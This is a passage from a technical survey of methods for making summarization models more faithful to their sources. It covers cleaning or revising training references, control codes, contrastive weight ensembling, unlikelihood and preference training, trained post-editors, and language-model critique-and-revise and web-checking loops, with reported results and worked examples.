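Adams and colleagues trained Longformer, a network for long documents, on each version of the references. In the table below, the hallucination rate is the share of a summary's medical entities that do not appear in the notes. Coverage is the share of the reference's supported entities that the summary includes. They used a separate entailment model to check whether the notes support each sentence.

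| Training references | Hallucination rate (%) | Sentences judged supported (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Original, with loss truncation | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Original, with unsupported entities masked | 33.8 | 55.0 | 47.7 |
| Filtered | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Each unsupported sentence replaced by the closest note sentence | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Revised, less abstractive | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
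| Revised, more abstractive | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Filtering halved the hallucination rate but slightly lowered coverage, while revision cut the rate much further and raised coverage. When the group repeated the experiment with BART, the hallucination rates were 38.9% for original references, 22.9% for filtered ones and 7.3% to 9.1% for revised ones.

The filtered references were nearly as clean as the revised ones. The notes supported 95.7% of the entities in the filtered references, compared with 96.8% and 97.6% in the two sets that the reviser wrote. The number of examples, 6,000 filtered against 45,000 revised, may therefore explain much of the difference between the summarizers, which would support the case for keeping flawed pairs. But the revised references also contained about half as many entities as the filtered ones. The group did not train a summarizer on 6,000 revised references,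 which would have shown how much the amount of data matters.

Copying the closest note sentence did almost as well as the reviser on these scores. But the resulting summaries had other flaws, including note headings such as "Transfer note" and long lists of heart rates and blood pressures. The reviser's main advantage may be that its references still read like a doctor's summary.

Choosing among ten candidate revisions also mattered a lot. When the group removed the codes and took a single revision of each sentence, the share of summary sentences judged supported fell from 76.3% to 62.5%, barely above the 61.6% for filtering.

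An experienced clinician rated the summaries of ten hospital stays from 1 to 5, which took four full days.

| Rating | Original | Filtered | Revised, more abstractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the notes | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Both remedies made summaries much more consistent with the notes. Revision scored only 0.3 points higher than filtering on average, or three points in total across ten summaries, which is too little to rank them. The automatic hallucination rates, 5.6% and 18.4%, differ much more, perhaps because they don't count intrinsic errors like the one about BiPAP.

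Coherence was worse after revision. The group suspects this is because the reviser rewrites each sentence without regard to its place in the summary, so a heavily revised reference can lose the usual order of illness, treatment and outcome. The ratings varied widely, though, and the revised version scored highest for three of the ten stays.

### Using the reviser on finished summaries

A model that corrects reference summaries can also correct generated ones. Adams and colleagues took summaries from the summarizer trained on the original references and gave the correction model each sentence with its matching notes. Copying from the notes would make any summary more faithful, so they compared only sentences with similar amounts of copying. The entailment model classified more of the corrected sentences as supported than uncorrected ones. The gain shrank as copying increased, because heavily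 copied sentences were mostly faithful already.

The improvement was much larger when the group kept only the best candidate for each sentence. But they chose that candidate with an entailment model and then measured success by entailment, which favors the chosen candidates. They also did not compare the corrected drafts with summaries from the retrained model, so the experiment does not show whether the reviser is more useful before training or after.

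### Cleaning a hundred references by hand

Newer language models need far fewer examples, which makes manual revision practical. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used doctors' written instructions for patients leaving the hospital as reference summaries of the doctors' own account of the stay. Two final-year medical students found 286 unsupported or wrong statements in 100 of these references, and the group removed or replaced them. The marking alone took each student 36 hours.

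They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B once on the original 100 references and once on the cleaned ones. On 20 new cases, the average number of hallucinations per summary fell from 2.60 to 1.55, while the average number of missing key facts was about the same (3.73 compared with 3.77). Since the two training sets had the same sources and the same size, this is cleaner evidence for revision than the MIMIC-III experiment, although 20 cases is a small test. The group did not try filtering, which might have left very few examples because the 100 references contained 286 errors.

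GPT-4 gained less. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations with five original references in its prompt, 0.40 with five cleaned ones, and 0.45 with no examples. For a model that can already do the task, cleaning may mainly undo the harm that bad examples cause, and leaving the examples out works about as well.

### Labeling examples by quality

An option that takes less work is to leave every reference as it is and label each example by how noisy it is. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, did this with control codes. A program scores each training example for noise, sorts the examples into five groups and puts a tag for the group at the start of the source. The model trains on all the examples and learns what kind of text goes with each tag. When the model is used after training, every source gets the tag for the cleanest group.

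One of her two scores counts words:

noise(x, y) = 1 − (number of different words in y that also occur in x) / (number of different words in y)

If the Goldsmith article contained every word of the simplified reference except "2016", the score would be 1 − 10/11, or 0.09. That reference would probably be placed in the cleanest group despite its unsupported year, so the score is more useful for finding references with a lot of outside material than those with a single wrong detail.

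The other score compares two models, one that reads the source and one that has only learned what references usually look like. A word counts as noise if the model with the source predicts a different word and the model without it gives the actual word a higher probability. Suppose a reference begins "is a french writer" and the source mentions the profession but not the nationality. The model with the source predicts "writer" after "a", while the model without it gives some probability to any nationality, so "french" counts as noise.

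Filippova tested the codes on WikiBio, where the source is a table of facts about a person and the reference is a sentence from a biography. Raters judged sentences generated for 200 tables. They called 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 76% when the codes came from the word-count score and 66% when they came from the two-model score. The ordinary model's sentences covered 4.5 facts on average, compared with 4.3 for the word-count score and 4.5 for the two-model score. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data did much worse on automatic scores, but Filippova did not have people rate it.

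Adams and colleagues found that the codes barely changed the hallucination rate in hospital summaries, which fell from 36.8% to 36.5% with the Longformer and rose from 38.9% to 40.3% with BART. They don't explain the result. A single tag may be too coarse to show the model which parts are unsupported, because a hospital reference is much longer than WikiBio's one sentence and usually mixes supported and unsupported statements.

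### Subtracting what a model learns from bad examples

Choubey and colleagues give the noisiest examples a use of their own in CaPE, short for Contrastive Parameter Ensembling. They first train a base model on all pairs. They then fine-tune one copy of it on the cleanest pairs (the expert) and another on the noisiest (the anti-expert). The final model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are

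θ_CaPE = θ_base + α(θ_expert − θ_anti-expert)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the expert and 0.46 in the anti-expert. With α = 0.4, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.528. The expert and anti-expert both learn the style and content of the references, so the subtraction should largely cancel those changes and leave mostly the difference between training on clean data and training on noisy data. The calculation happens once, and the finished model is as fast as the original.

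The group chose α so that ROUGE-1 and entity recall stayed within 1% of the base model's values on validation data. For the results in the table below, they selected the clean pairs by dependency-arc entailment and the noisy pairs by entity precision. The last row is from a test with α set to 1.

| Model on XSum | Summaries with no unsupported link (%) | Entity precision (%) | Entity recall (%) | ROUGE-1 |
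|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.8 | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.3 |
| Expert alone | 41.4 | 67.7 | 53.0 | 44.8 |
| CaPE | 40.6 | 68.2 | 53.9 | 45.1 |
| CaPE with α = 1 | 48.8 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 43.6 |

At the moderate setting, CaPE is hardly more faithful than the expert alone. Most of the gain on XSum could therefore come from training on all the pairs and then on the clean ones, with no separate use of the noisy ones. The anti-expert seems to matter more at α = 1, where faithfulness rises much further and ROUGE-1 drops by almost two points. It also helped on CNN/DailyMail, where the share of summaries with no unsupported link was 75.0% for the base model, 80.4% for the expert and 83.0% for CaPE.

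Human judges saw less improvement than the automatic metrics indicated. They compared CaPE at the moderate setting with the base model on 100 articles from each dataset. On XSum, CaPE's summary was more consistent with the article in 19% of cases and less consistent in 14%, with no difference in the other 67%. If the two models were equally faithful, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. On CNN/DailyMail, CaPE's summary was more consistent in 6% of cases and less consistent in 2%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The judges did not rate the version with α = 1, which had the largest gain on the automatic metrics.

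### Learning from a model's own mistakes

Huang and colleagues question whether the references are worth repairing, because people often prefer summaries by language models to the references in standard datasets. Their October 2025 study instead used 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, written by four small language models. GPT-4o marked unfaithful passages in 47,678 of them. Most of the words in those unfaithful summaries were fine, since GPT-4o marked between 8% and 43% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

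The group's baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful summaries alone, which amounts to filtering. Any improvement over it therefore comes from the unfaithful summaries. Unlikelihood training, their most effective method, uses the same kind of penalty as the hospital reviser but applies it only to the marked words:

loss = −(1 − ε) Σ log p(word in a faithful summary) − ε Σ log(1 − p(marked word))

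Here ε is the weight given to the bad examples. Gradient ascent, which they also tried, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on marked words. The reversed loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing a word's probability toward zero long after the model has stopped using the word. The unlikelihood penalty fades as the probability approaches zero. This may be why unlikelihood training still worked at ε = 0.7, while gradient ascent helped only at about 0.01 and could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text at higher values.

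Their remaining method, task vector negation, adds the weight changes from training on faithful summaries and subtracts those from training on unfaithful ones. At ε = 0.5, its formula matches CaPE's with α = 0.5, except that its base is a general language model instead of a trained summarizer.

G-Eval, a score for consistency from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o assigns, gave these results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training method | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum (chats) | XSum |
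|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.73 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Unlikelihood training | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| Task vector negation | 4.79 | 4.76 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training beat the baseline for all four models on all three datasets, by 0.06 to 0.24 points. Task vector negation made the smallest model (one billion parameters) worse on every dataset.

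In one chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday, and he tells her to text him the store's address. In the baseline's summary, Robert helps "by providing the address of the store", which is an intrinsic error. In the summary generated after unlikelihood training, he asks for the address, as he does in the chat.

These gains are small, and GPT-4o both marked the errors and graded the results. A separate automatic score, AlignScore, also rose in all 12 cases, which makes it less likely that the models had merely adapted to GPT-4o's judgments. But humans did not rate the summaries, and the study did not measure whether the more faithful summaries left out more content.

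Two 2026 studies train on pairs of summaries with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a source x, a better summary y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where p₀ is the model before this training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model must stay close to its starting point. The loss falls when the better summary becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

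When DPO used the deliberately spoiled summaries from *TrueBrief* as the worse examples, it raised the faithfulness score of a half-billion-parameter model to 0.77, compared with 0.73 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods scored 0.93 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.96 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models may seldom make the kinds of errors that the spoiled summaries contain, and so have little to learn from them.

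In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from a model's own errors. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a draft, a detector marked suspicious passages, and Llama revised the draft until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a set number of rounds. Each pair treated the revision as the better summary and the draft as the worse one. They tested the method on the patient-instruction task from Hegselmann's group, where clinicians judged the summaries without knowing which model had written each one.

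The clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the prompted model's summaries and 57 after ordinary fine-tuning on doctors' unrepaired references. Revising each draft when the model was in use brought the count to 22, and the best version of preference training brought it to 15. The summaries' average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so they did not become more faithful by leaving out what matters.

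Preference training reduced only unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. MedCat, the detector used to create the preference pairs, flags medical terms in a summary that are missing from the source, so it is poorly suited to finding contradictions. Yet when the group used the same detector to revise finished drafts, contradictions fell from 8 to 1, while unsupported statements rose slightly, from 21 to 24. For those revisions, Llama was given the source and instructed to check the whole draft, so it could fix errors that MedCat had not flagged.

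## The case for correcting the finished summary

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) recommends correcting the finished summary for users who can't retrain their summarizer, such as customers of a commercial model. *Improving Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization with Sentence Structure Pruning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that post-editing is more important than cleaning the training data, because it works with any summarizer and can be the last step before a reader sees the text.

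Supporters also argue that correcting a summary is easier than writing one. The summarizer has already selected the important content and put it into fluent sentences, so the editor may need to change only a word or two. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore expect an editor to need less training data than a summarizer. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) give an example of a draft that described "France's memorial day commemoration", although the article was about Israel. Their editor replaced "France's" with "Israel's" and left the rest alone.

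Small changes should also preserve most of a draft's overlap with the reference summary. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that its editors lower ROUGE by about 0.5 to 1.5 points on XSum and Gigaword, while summarizers with complex built-in factual controls often lose 5 to 10. This comparison somewhat overstates editing's advantage, since CaPE, which does not edit finished summaries, lost less than one point at its moderate setting.

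### Training an editor on artificial errors

Most trained editors learn as the hospital reviser did, from good summaries that a program has deliberately damaged. Cao's group started with a source d and its reference summary s from CNN/DailyMail, changed one detail to get a wrong summary s′, and trained BART to recover the original:

loss = −log p(s | s′, d)

BART suits this task because it was pretrained to restore damaged text. The group read 100 machine-written summaries and chose the four most common types of error to add.

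| Error type | How the program creates it | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | swaps a name for another of the same type in the source | 35,113 |
| Pronoun | swaps a pronoun for another in the same grammatical case | 20,204 |
| Date | swaps a date for another in the source | 16,858 |
| Number | swaps a number for another in the source | 13,408 |

One reference summary reported that 100 passengers and crew members had fallen ill on a cruise ship. The program changed the number to 95, the article's count of sick passengers alone. Looking up "95" in the article would not reveal the mistake, so the editor has to learn what each number refers to.

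The program damaged only 30% of the 287,227 references. For the rest, s′ is identical to s, so the editor learns to return the summary unchanged. Without such examples, it would learn that every draft contains a mistake. The group chose 30% to match an earlier estimate of how often real summaries contain factual errors. Later groups damaged 50% or 80%.

If the references themselves contain unsupported content, an editor trained this way would learn to keep it, as with the "2016" in the Goldsmith reference. Fabbri and colleagues measured the effect on XSum with an editor that fills in blanked-out names. It raised the entity precision of BART's drafts from 61.6% to only 62.0% when trained on all the references, but to 74.3% when trained only on those whose names all appear in the source. Someone who chooses editing may therefore still have to filter the editor's training data, but can leave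 the summarizer unchanged.

Other researchers have varied this approach. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes an editor trained on 3 million examples from CNN/DailyMail. Some are paraphrases made by translating a summary into another language and back, which can teach an editor that different wording is not an error. *Domain-specific Guided Summarization for Mental Health Posts* (2024) follows a specialist summarizer with a BART editor trained on artificial errors.

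The method has also spread to other kinds of text. *PURR* (2023) introduced a small editor that learns to undo errors inserted by a language model. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) trained its editor, FAVA, on artificial errors because ChatGPT did poorly at detailed editing when simply prompted. *FRED* (2025) applies the approach to answers about financial documents, using versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3.

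In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert about 90,000 errors into correct summaries, answers and other texts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to name the type of error, mark it and correct it in one pass. When annotators checked 1,240 of the artificial examples, only 66% met the group's criteria without changes, so even a strong model often failed to produce the kind of error requested.

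### Replacing names and numbers

Editors differ mainly in what they may change. Fabbri's group illustrates this with a summary of an article about the 2015 collapse in oil prices. The first half of the summary reads "Wall Street markets closed lower on the last trading day of 2015", and the second half reads "oil prices languished at $28 a barrel for much of the year". The $28 price does not appear in the article, which puts Brent crude at $37.60 that day, down 35% over the year.

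The editors in Dong and colleagues' 2020 study, which they call SpanFact, may change only names, dates and numbers. They blank out an entity in the draft and use a BERT model, already trained to answer questions about a text, to find the words in the source that belong there. For each position i in the source, the model computes a score aᵢ for the start of the answer and a score bᵢ for its end, and turns them into probabilities:

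p(start = i) = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

p(end = i) = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

The program then copies the words between the most likely start and end, up to about ten tokens. Training doesn't require any wrong names, because a reference summary with an entity blanked out serves as the damaged summary. If the missing entity does not appear in the source, the model learns to give "no answer". When it gives that output for a draft, the program puts the draft's original entity back.

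One version of SpanFact blanks out and refills one entity at a time, so other entities in the sentence may still be wrong when it fills each blank. Another version blanks out all the entities first, then fills them from left to right. The first version did better on CNN/DailyMail, where drafts contain few errors, while the second scored higher on the FactCC classifier for XSum, where drafts contain many.

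Both versions can correct only entities. One draft summary read "12 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting", but according to the source sentence, 8 of the 12 victims died. SpanFact changed the 12 to 8 but left "shooting", which the source sentence does not mention.

SpanFact would probably replace $28 with $37.60 in the oil summary. The summary would then claim that oil languished at $37.60 for much of the year, although the article gives that price for a single day. The edit would have replaced an extrinsic error with an intrinsic one, as in the hospital reviser's sentence about BiPAP.

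Chen's group instead creates several versions of the draft and chooses among them. A program looks for entities that seem to be missing from the source and replaces each with entities of the same type from the source. A BART model then scores every version, including the original draft, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. To train this model, the group used XSum references whose entities all appear in the source, along with copies containing wrong swaps. Part of the loss is

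ranking loss = max(0, score of wrong version − score of reference + γ)

where γ is the required margin. If γ is 0.1, a reference that scores 0.70 and a wrong version that scores 0.65 still add 0.05 to the loss, so training pushes the scores further apart.

The method changed only 13.3% of BART's XSum drafts. It kept the original in another 48.3%, and the remaining 38.4% had no suspicious entity or no suitable replacement. The method also left the oil summary unchanged. The article contains another price, so the model may have scored the original above the version with $37.60.

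Swapping does the most damage when the source lacks the right answer. In a draft about former German chancellor Helmut Kohl, the editor changed his age at death from 87 to 39. The article did not give his age, but 87 was correct. In a sample of changed summaries, the share with intrinsic errors rose from 1.7% to 29.1%, although many more summaries became faithful.

In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) aimed to build a faster editor. For each sentence of the draft, their program retrieves the two most similar sentences from the source. A BERT model reads the draft and the retrieved sentences together and estimates the probability that each entity in the draft is wrong. If the probability is above 0.5, the model compares the entity with every entity in the retrieved sentences and substitutes the best match if that match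 also scores above 0.5.

One draft named Valerie Braham as a victim of a terror attack in Paris, and the editor correctly replaced her name with that of her husband, Philippe. Another draft had a person's name where the source says "the front porch". The editor detected the error but could not fix it, because its candidate replacements were all named entities. The editor would make the same change to the oil summary as SpanFact if $37.60 scored high enough, and would otherwise leave the summary unchanged.

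### Rewriting the whole summary

The 2020 editor from Cao's group generates the entire summary again, so it can change any word. However, its training examples contain only single swaps, and its edits mostly follow that pattern. One draft read "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition", but according to the article, 147 people were killed and 19 were in critical condition. The editor changed 147 to 19 but kept the 142 students, so the summary counted 142 students among 19 people. It also turned a correct statement that nitrogen causes a quick loss of consciousness into one about the "Netherlands". On real drafts, it fixed only 11 of 62 wrong summaries.

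In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) trained their editor, FactEdit, on a wider range of errors. A program blanks out the subject, the object or the phrase linking them in a reference sentence, and a language model generates candidates to fill the gap. The top candidates are likely to be right, so the group used those ranked 5th to 15th, which should be plausible but wrong. They checked 500 of these and found that more than 90% were wrong. The editor can therefore learn to correct false verbs as well as false names, though it also learns to change some phrases that were already correct.

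When FactEdit corrects a sentence, it reads the rest of the draft and the most relevant passages of the source. The rest of the draft can help it fix mistakes such as a wrong pronoun, which may look correct when the sentence is read on its own.

Fabbri's group tested a third rewriting editor, which Adams's group had developed for hospital references, after retraining it on news. The editor used information from the article to correct the oil price to $37.60, which the swapping method had failed to do, and to add that prices were down 35% over the year.

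The freedom to add information can also lead the reviser to introduce new errors. Another draft reported that a US contractor held hostage in Syria for more than three years had been freed. The reviser removed the length of his captivity and wrote that he was "freed by Czech authorities". According to the article, the Czech government had only "helped secure his release".

### Cutting what the source does not support

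If the source doesn't contain the right detail, the simplest correction is to delete the wrong one. In *FactPEGASUS*, Wan and Bansal (2022) wrote rules for doing this to reference summaries, and Fabbri's group later applied them to drafts. The rules require no training. They use a parser to delete every entity missing from the source, most of the words that depend on it, and any preposition left with nothing attached.

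The rules work well for a phrase like "in Lancashire" but badly for subjects and objects. They turned "Great Britain's Becky James won her second Olympic silver" into "Won her second Olympic silver". In a how-to article, they turned "Call 911 if you think you are in danger" into "Call if you think you are in danger". In the oil summary, the rules removed the unsupported price but left markets that "closed lower on 2015" and prices that "languished at a for much of the year".

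Fabbri's group built CompEdit to remove such details without breaking the sentence. They first trained a BART model to expand short sentences by adding given entities, using an existing collection of long sentences paired with shorter versions. They then used this model to add one to three further entities from the article to XSum references whose names all appear in that article. CompEdit learned to turn these longer summaries, with markers around the added entities, back into the originals. When CompEdit is used, a program puts markers around every entity in the draft summary that does not appear in the article.

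CompEdit removed the false price from the oil summary, but it also removed "on the last trading day of 2015". The result is fluent, but readers no longer learn which day the markets fell. CompEdit also can't fix intrinsic errors, because it marks only entities that are absent from the source. It sometimes leaves a marked entity in place, especially a familiar one such as a world leader's name.

Hu's group can also remove phrases that contain no names or numbers, which matters because 22.5% of the incorrect sentences in their data had no recognizable entity. Their method parses a draft into a tree of phrases and tries cutting one branch at a time. To find out which cuts keep a sentence grammatical, they tested different kinds on 1,000 XSum references. Removing a prepositional phrase made the sentence ungrammatical in about 5% of cases, compared with 37% for removing the subject. The method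 tries only the 20 kinds of cut least likely to break the grammar and discards any result that a grammar classifier rejects. It keeps a cut only if five automatic faithfulness scores all improve.

This method might handle the oil summary best. "At $28 a barrel" is a prepositional phrase, so the editor could remove it and keep the date. But all five scores would have to improve, and Hu's group found that the scores are sensitive to different kinds of error and agree only weakly.

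Pruning also works well with replacement. One draft said someone had donated art "worth more than 100,000" to a museum in County Durham. The article gives no value and says the collection is going to the Victoria and Albert Museum. Pruning removed the value, and an editor that replaces entities then corrected the museum.

### Running time, grammar and the choice of drafts

Not every editor doubles the running time. On the same graphics card, the replacement editor from Lee's group processed 4,024 summaries per minute, while an editor that generates text processed 933. Their accuracy on artificial errors was almost equal. SpanFact's one-at-a-time version runs once per entity, and a typical CNN/DailyMail reference has about five entities. Pruning can take far longer. For a draft with eight branches to try, the program may need 5 runs to score the draft and another 48 to check the grammar and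 faithfulness of each cut.

Whether editing preserves fluency depends on the editor. Fabbri's group applied several editors to BART's draft summaries for XSum and used a classifier to score the grammar of the edited versions from 0 to 100.

| Editor | Drafts changed (%) | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8 |
| Filling blanks, trained on clean references | 60.3 | 98.4 |
| Swapping and ranking | 15.1 | 98.5 |
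| Rewriting, with the reviser from Adams's group | 61.8 | 98.8 |
| Deleting by rule | 67.1 | 93.3 |
| Compression | 54.3 | 98.6 |

Only rule-based deletion clearly made the grammar worse, but the results were less reassuring when Hu's group tested editors on XSum summaries from older systems. A rewriting editor like the one from Cao's group lowered the grammar score from 92.6 to 86.8, and swapping lowered it to 89.7. Compression and pruning raised it to 96.5 and 94.6, perhaps because some of the text they removed was ungrammatical.

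An edit can leave a summary grammatical and still change what it emphasizes. Xie and Ni warn that in financial news, heavy rewriting could turn a report about an earnings surprise into one about a regulatory risk, even if the source supports every fact. They therefore designed their system, which prompts general language models instead of training an editor, to change as little as possible.

Someone also has to decide which drafts to edit. FactEdit often rewrites correct summaries, so Balachandran's group tried editing only the drafts that FactCC labeled unfaithful. They scored the results with a version of the dependency-arc method, which does not rely on FactCC's judgments. BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries scored 72.6 before editing, 78.9 after editing every draft and 81.7 after editing only the flagged ones. For a summarizer that mostly copies from the source, editing lowered the score from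 93.1 to 90.3 with every draft edited and to 90.9 with only the flagged ones edited. On XSum, where most drafts contain errors, selecting drafts first made no difference.

Choosing which drafts to edit therefore depends on a detector, just as filtering does. If the detector misses an error, the reader sees that error, and if it flags a good draft, the editor may damage it. Fabbri's group advises great care before using such editors in public products, because many errors remain. Balachandran's group also recommends checking the corrected summaries with a detector before anyone relies on them. For each flagged article, a cautious system would run the summarizer, a detector, the editor and a detector again.

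## Language models as checkers and editors

The editors described so far need thousands of artificial errors to learn from, and they work best with a separate detector that selects which drafts to edit. A general language model can do both the detection and the editing from written instructions.

Suppose a draft summary of the Goldsmith article reads "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan is Zac Goldsmith's likely rival in the 2016 election". The model splits it into three claims: Khan is a former mayor of London, he is Goldsmith's likely rival, and the election is in 2016. It checks each claim against the article and finds support only for the second. It writes a short critique listing these findings, then uses it to revise the draft in response to another prompt. The result might be "Sadiq Khan is Zac Goldsmith's likely rival in the London mayoral election". The model repeats the check and revision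 until it finds no more errors or reaches a set number of rounds.

Like the trained editors that rewrite whole summaries, it can change any word, including words that were right.

### Up to five rounds of editing

Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, tested a simpler loop in which a model rates the summary as a whole. After seeing two rated examples, the model rates the summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 5, the same model edits the summary in a new session and then rates the result. The loop ends at a rating of 5 or after five rounds. When rating and editing shared one session, the model changed far fewer summaries.

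The test summaries came from FRANK, a collection of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries in which annotators had labeled the errors. The table below shows how well the critic and three older metrics agreed with those annotators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Judge | Correlation, CNN/DailyMail | Correlation, XSum | Balanced accuracy, CNN/DailyMail | Balanced accuracy, XSum |
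|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as critic | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral 8x7B as critic | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| QAFactEval | 0.65 | 0.31 | – | – |
| FactCC | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Dependency-arc entailment | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The critics' ratings matched human judgment at least as closely as the older metrics did. But the loop uses the critic only to determine whether a draft needs editing, and on XSum the 2020 dependency-arc method did this better than any of the language models.

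Lee and colleagues compared four editing prompts. With the plain prompt, the model only had to write a more consistent summary. With the others, it first had to quote the inconsistent passage, name the type of error, or do both, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. With Mixtral on XSum, quoting the passage raised the QAFactEval score from 2.55 to 2.71, while naming the error type lowered it to 2.46. Yet the quoted passages overlapped little with those that annotators had marked, and supplying the annotators' passages instead raised the score only to 2.75. The group concludes that reasoning about the error matters more than locating it exactly. Alternatively, the model may rewrite so much of a one-sentence summary that the location hardly matters.

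On all of FRANK, Llama raised the average QAFactEval score from 2.43 to 3.64, compared with 2.68 for CompEdit, the trained editor that deletes unsupported names. Llama raised the dependency-arc score only from 0.795 to 0.803, while Mixtral raised it to 0.941. Llama's reported "editing success rate" of 98.6% is the share of unfaithful drafts that it changed, whether or not the change helped.

Most summaries passed the critic within four rounds. The group reports an improvement of about 50% between the first and last rounds, but shows the rounds in between only as plots of individual scores. In one XSum draft, Leyton Orient were relegated after losing to Dagenham & Redbridge. In the first round, the editor wrote that Dagenham had won and could still avoid relegation, which was also wrong. Three rounds later, the summary correctly stated that Dagenham had lost and been relegated. The summary's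 QAFactEval scores over the four rounds were 0, 0.74, 0.78 and 2.45.

Another draft got worse with each round. It stated that Russia's lower house of parliament had approved a bill on new passports for Russian citizens, and annotators marked only the word "parliament" as wrong. The editor instead rewrote the part about passports and added a phrase about Ukrainians facing a "brown threat". Its next two rounds of edits focused on this new topic. The score fell from 3.86 to 3.49 and then to 1.53, and the critic then labeled the summary faithful.

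For a human evaluation, the group used GPT-4 as both critic and editor on 292 summaries. Judges found 203 of the edited summaries consistent with the article when the prompt asked for both the passage and the error type, 191 when it asked for the passage alone, and 160 when it asked for the type alone. Even the best prompt left 30% of the summaries inconsistent. The group doesn't report how many were consistent before editing, so readers can't tell how many GPT-4 repaired. All the drafts came from older summarizers, whose mistakes are often cruder than those of current models.

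The loop is also slow. On one test set, Llama needed 32 hours on four graphics cards, while CompEdit needed 1.3 hours on one.

### Checking against the web

Other systems look for evidence outside the source. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) compares two of them, RARR and Chain-of-Verification. Both have a model write questions about the draft, answer them from evidence and rewrite the draft to fit the answers. RARR's prompts include six worked examples, which teach the model to make small changes, while Chain-of-Verification gives no examples and leaves the model free to make larger ones.

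The group ran both with GPT-4o-mini on the news part of SummEdits, a benchmark made by changing a few words in correct summaries. In the table below, distance measures how much the result's wording differs from that of the correct summary, from 0 (identical) to 1. A language model assigned the factuality score, and an entailment model estimated how likely the result was to contradict the correct summary.

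| Evidence | Method | Distance | Factuality (0–100) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | Chain-of-Verification | 0.51 | 45 | 42 |
| The model's own memory | RARR | 0.10 | 62 | 40 |
| Bing search snippets | Chain-of-Verification | 0.55 | 46 | 35 |
| Bing search snippets | RARR | 0.14 | 60 | 35 |
| The original article | Chain-of-Verification | 0.49 | 63 | 18 |
| The original article | RARR | 0.21 | 67 | 19 |

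RARR had a better factuality score than Chain-of-Verification with every kind of evidence. Twenty-five people rated ten pairs of results and gave RARR an average of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for Chain-of-Verification. They judged that 15% of RARR's results and 32% of Chain-of-Verification's contradicted the correct summary.

Chain-of-Verification often returned much longer texts. One altered draft described Ozy Media, a struggling digital start-up, as "triumphant" and "thriving". RARR corrected both words and kept the sentence. Chain-of-Verification wrote a paragraph that named the chief executive and reported his arrest, but also stated that there was no news of his arrest, and added that the chairman had stepped down. Longer texts can also score well on overall quality despite being less factual. When the group replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B and used Bing snippets, Chain-of-Verification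 beat RARR on overall quality, 68 to 64, but lost on factuality, 46 to 59.

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search. Their table supports this only in part, since Bing snippets lowered the contradiction rate but gave RARR a slightly worse factuality score than the model's memory alone did. The original article helped far more than either, and anyone correcting a summary already has it.

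A web search tests whether a claim is true, while a comparison with the source tests whether the summary is faithful. A search would confirm that the London election took place in 2016, so the editor would keep the year even though the article doesn't contain it. If the summary repeated a newspaper's incorrect figure, a search might lead the editor to replace that faithful figure with one the source contradicts. The chairman may have left Ozy Media, but unless the article reports it, the editor has added an extrinsic error. This difference rarely shows up in SummEdits, because altering a detail in a correct news summary usually makes it both false and unsupported.

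### When a model checks its own work

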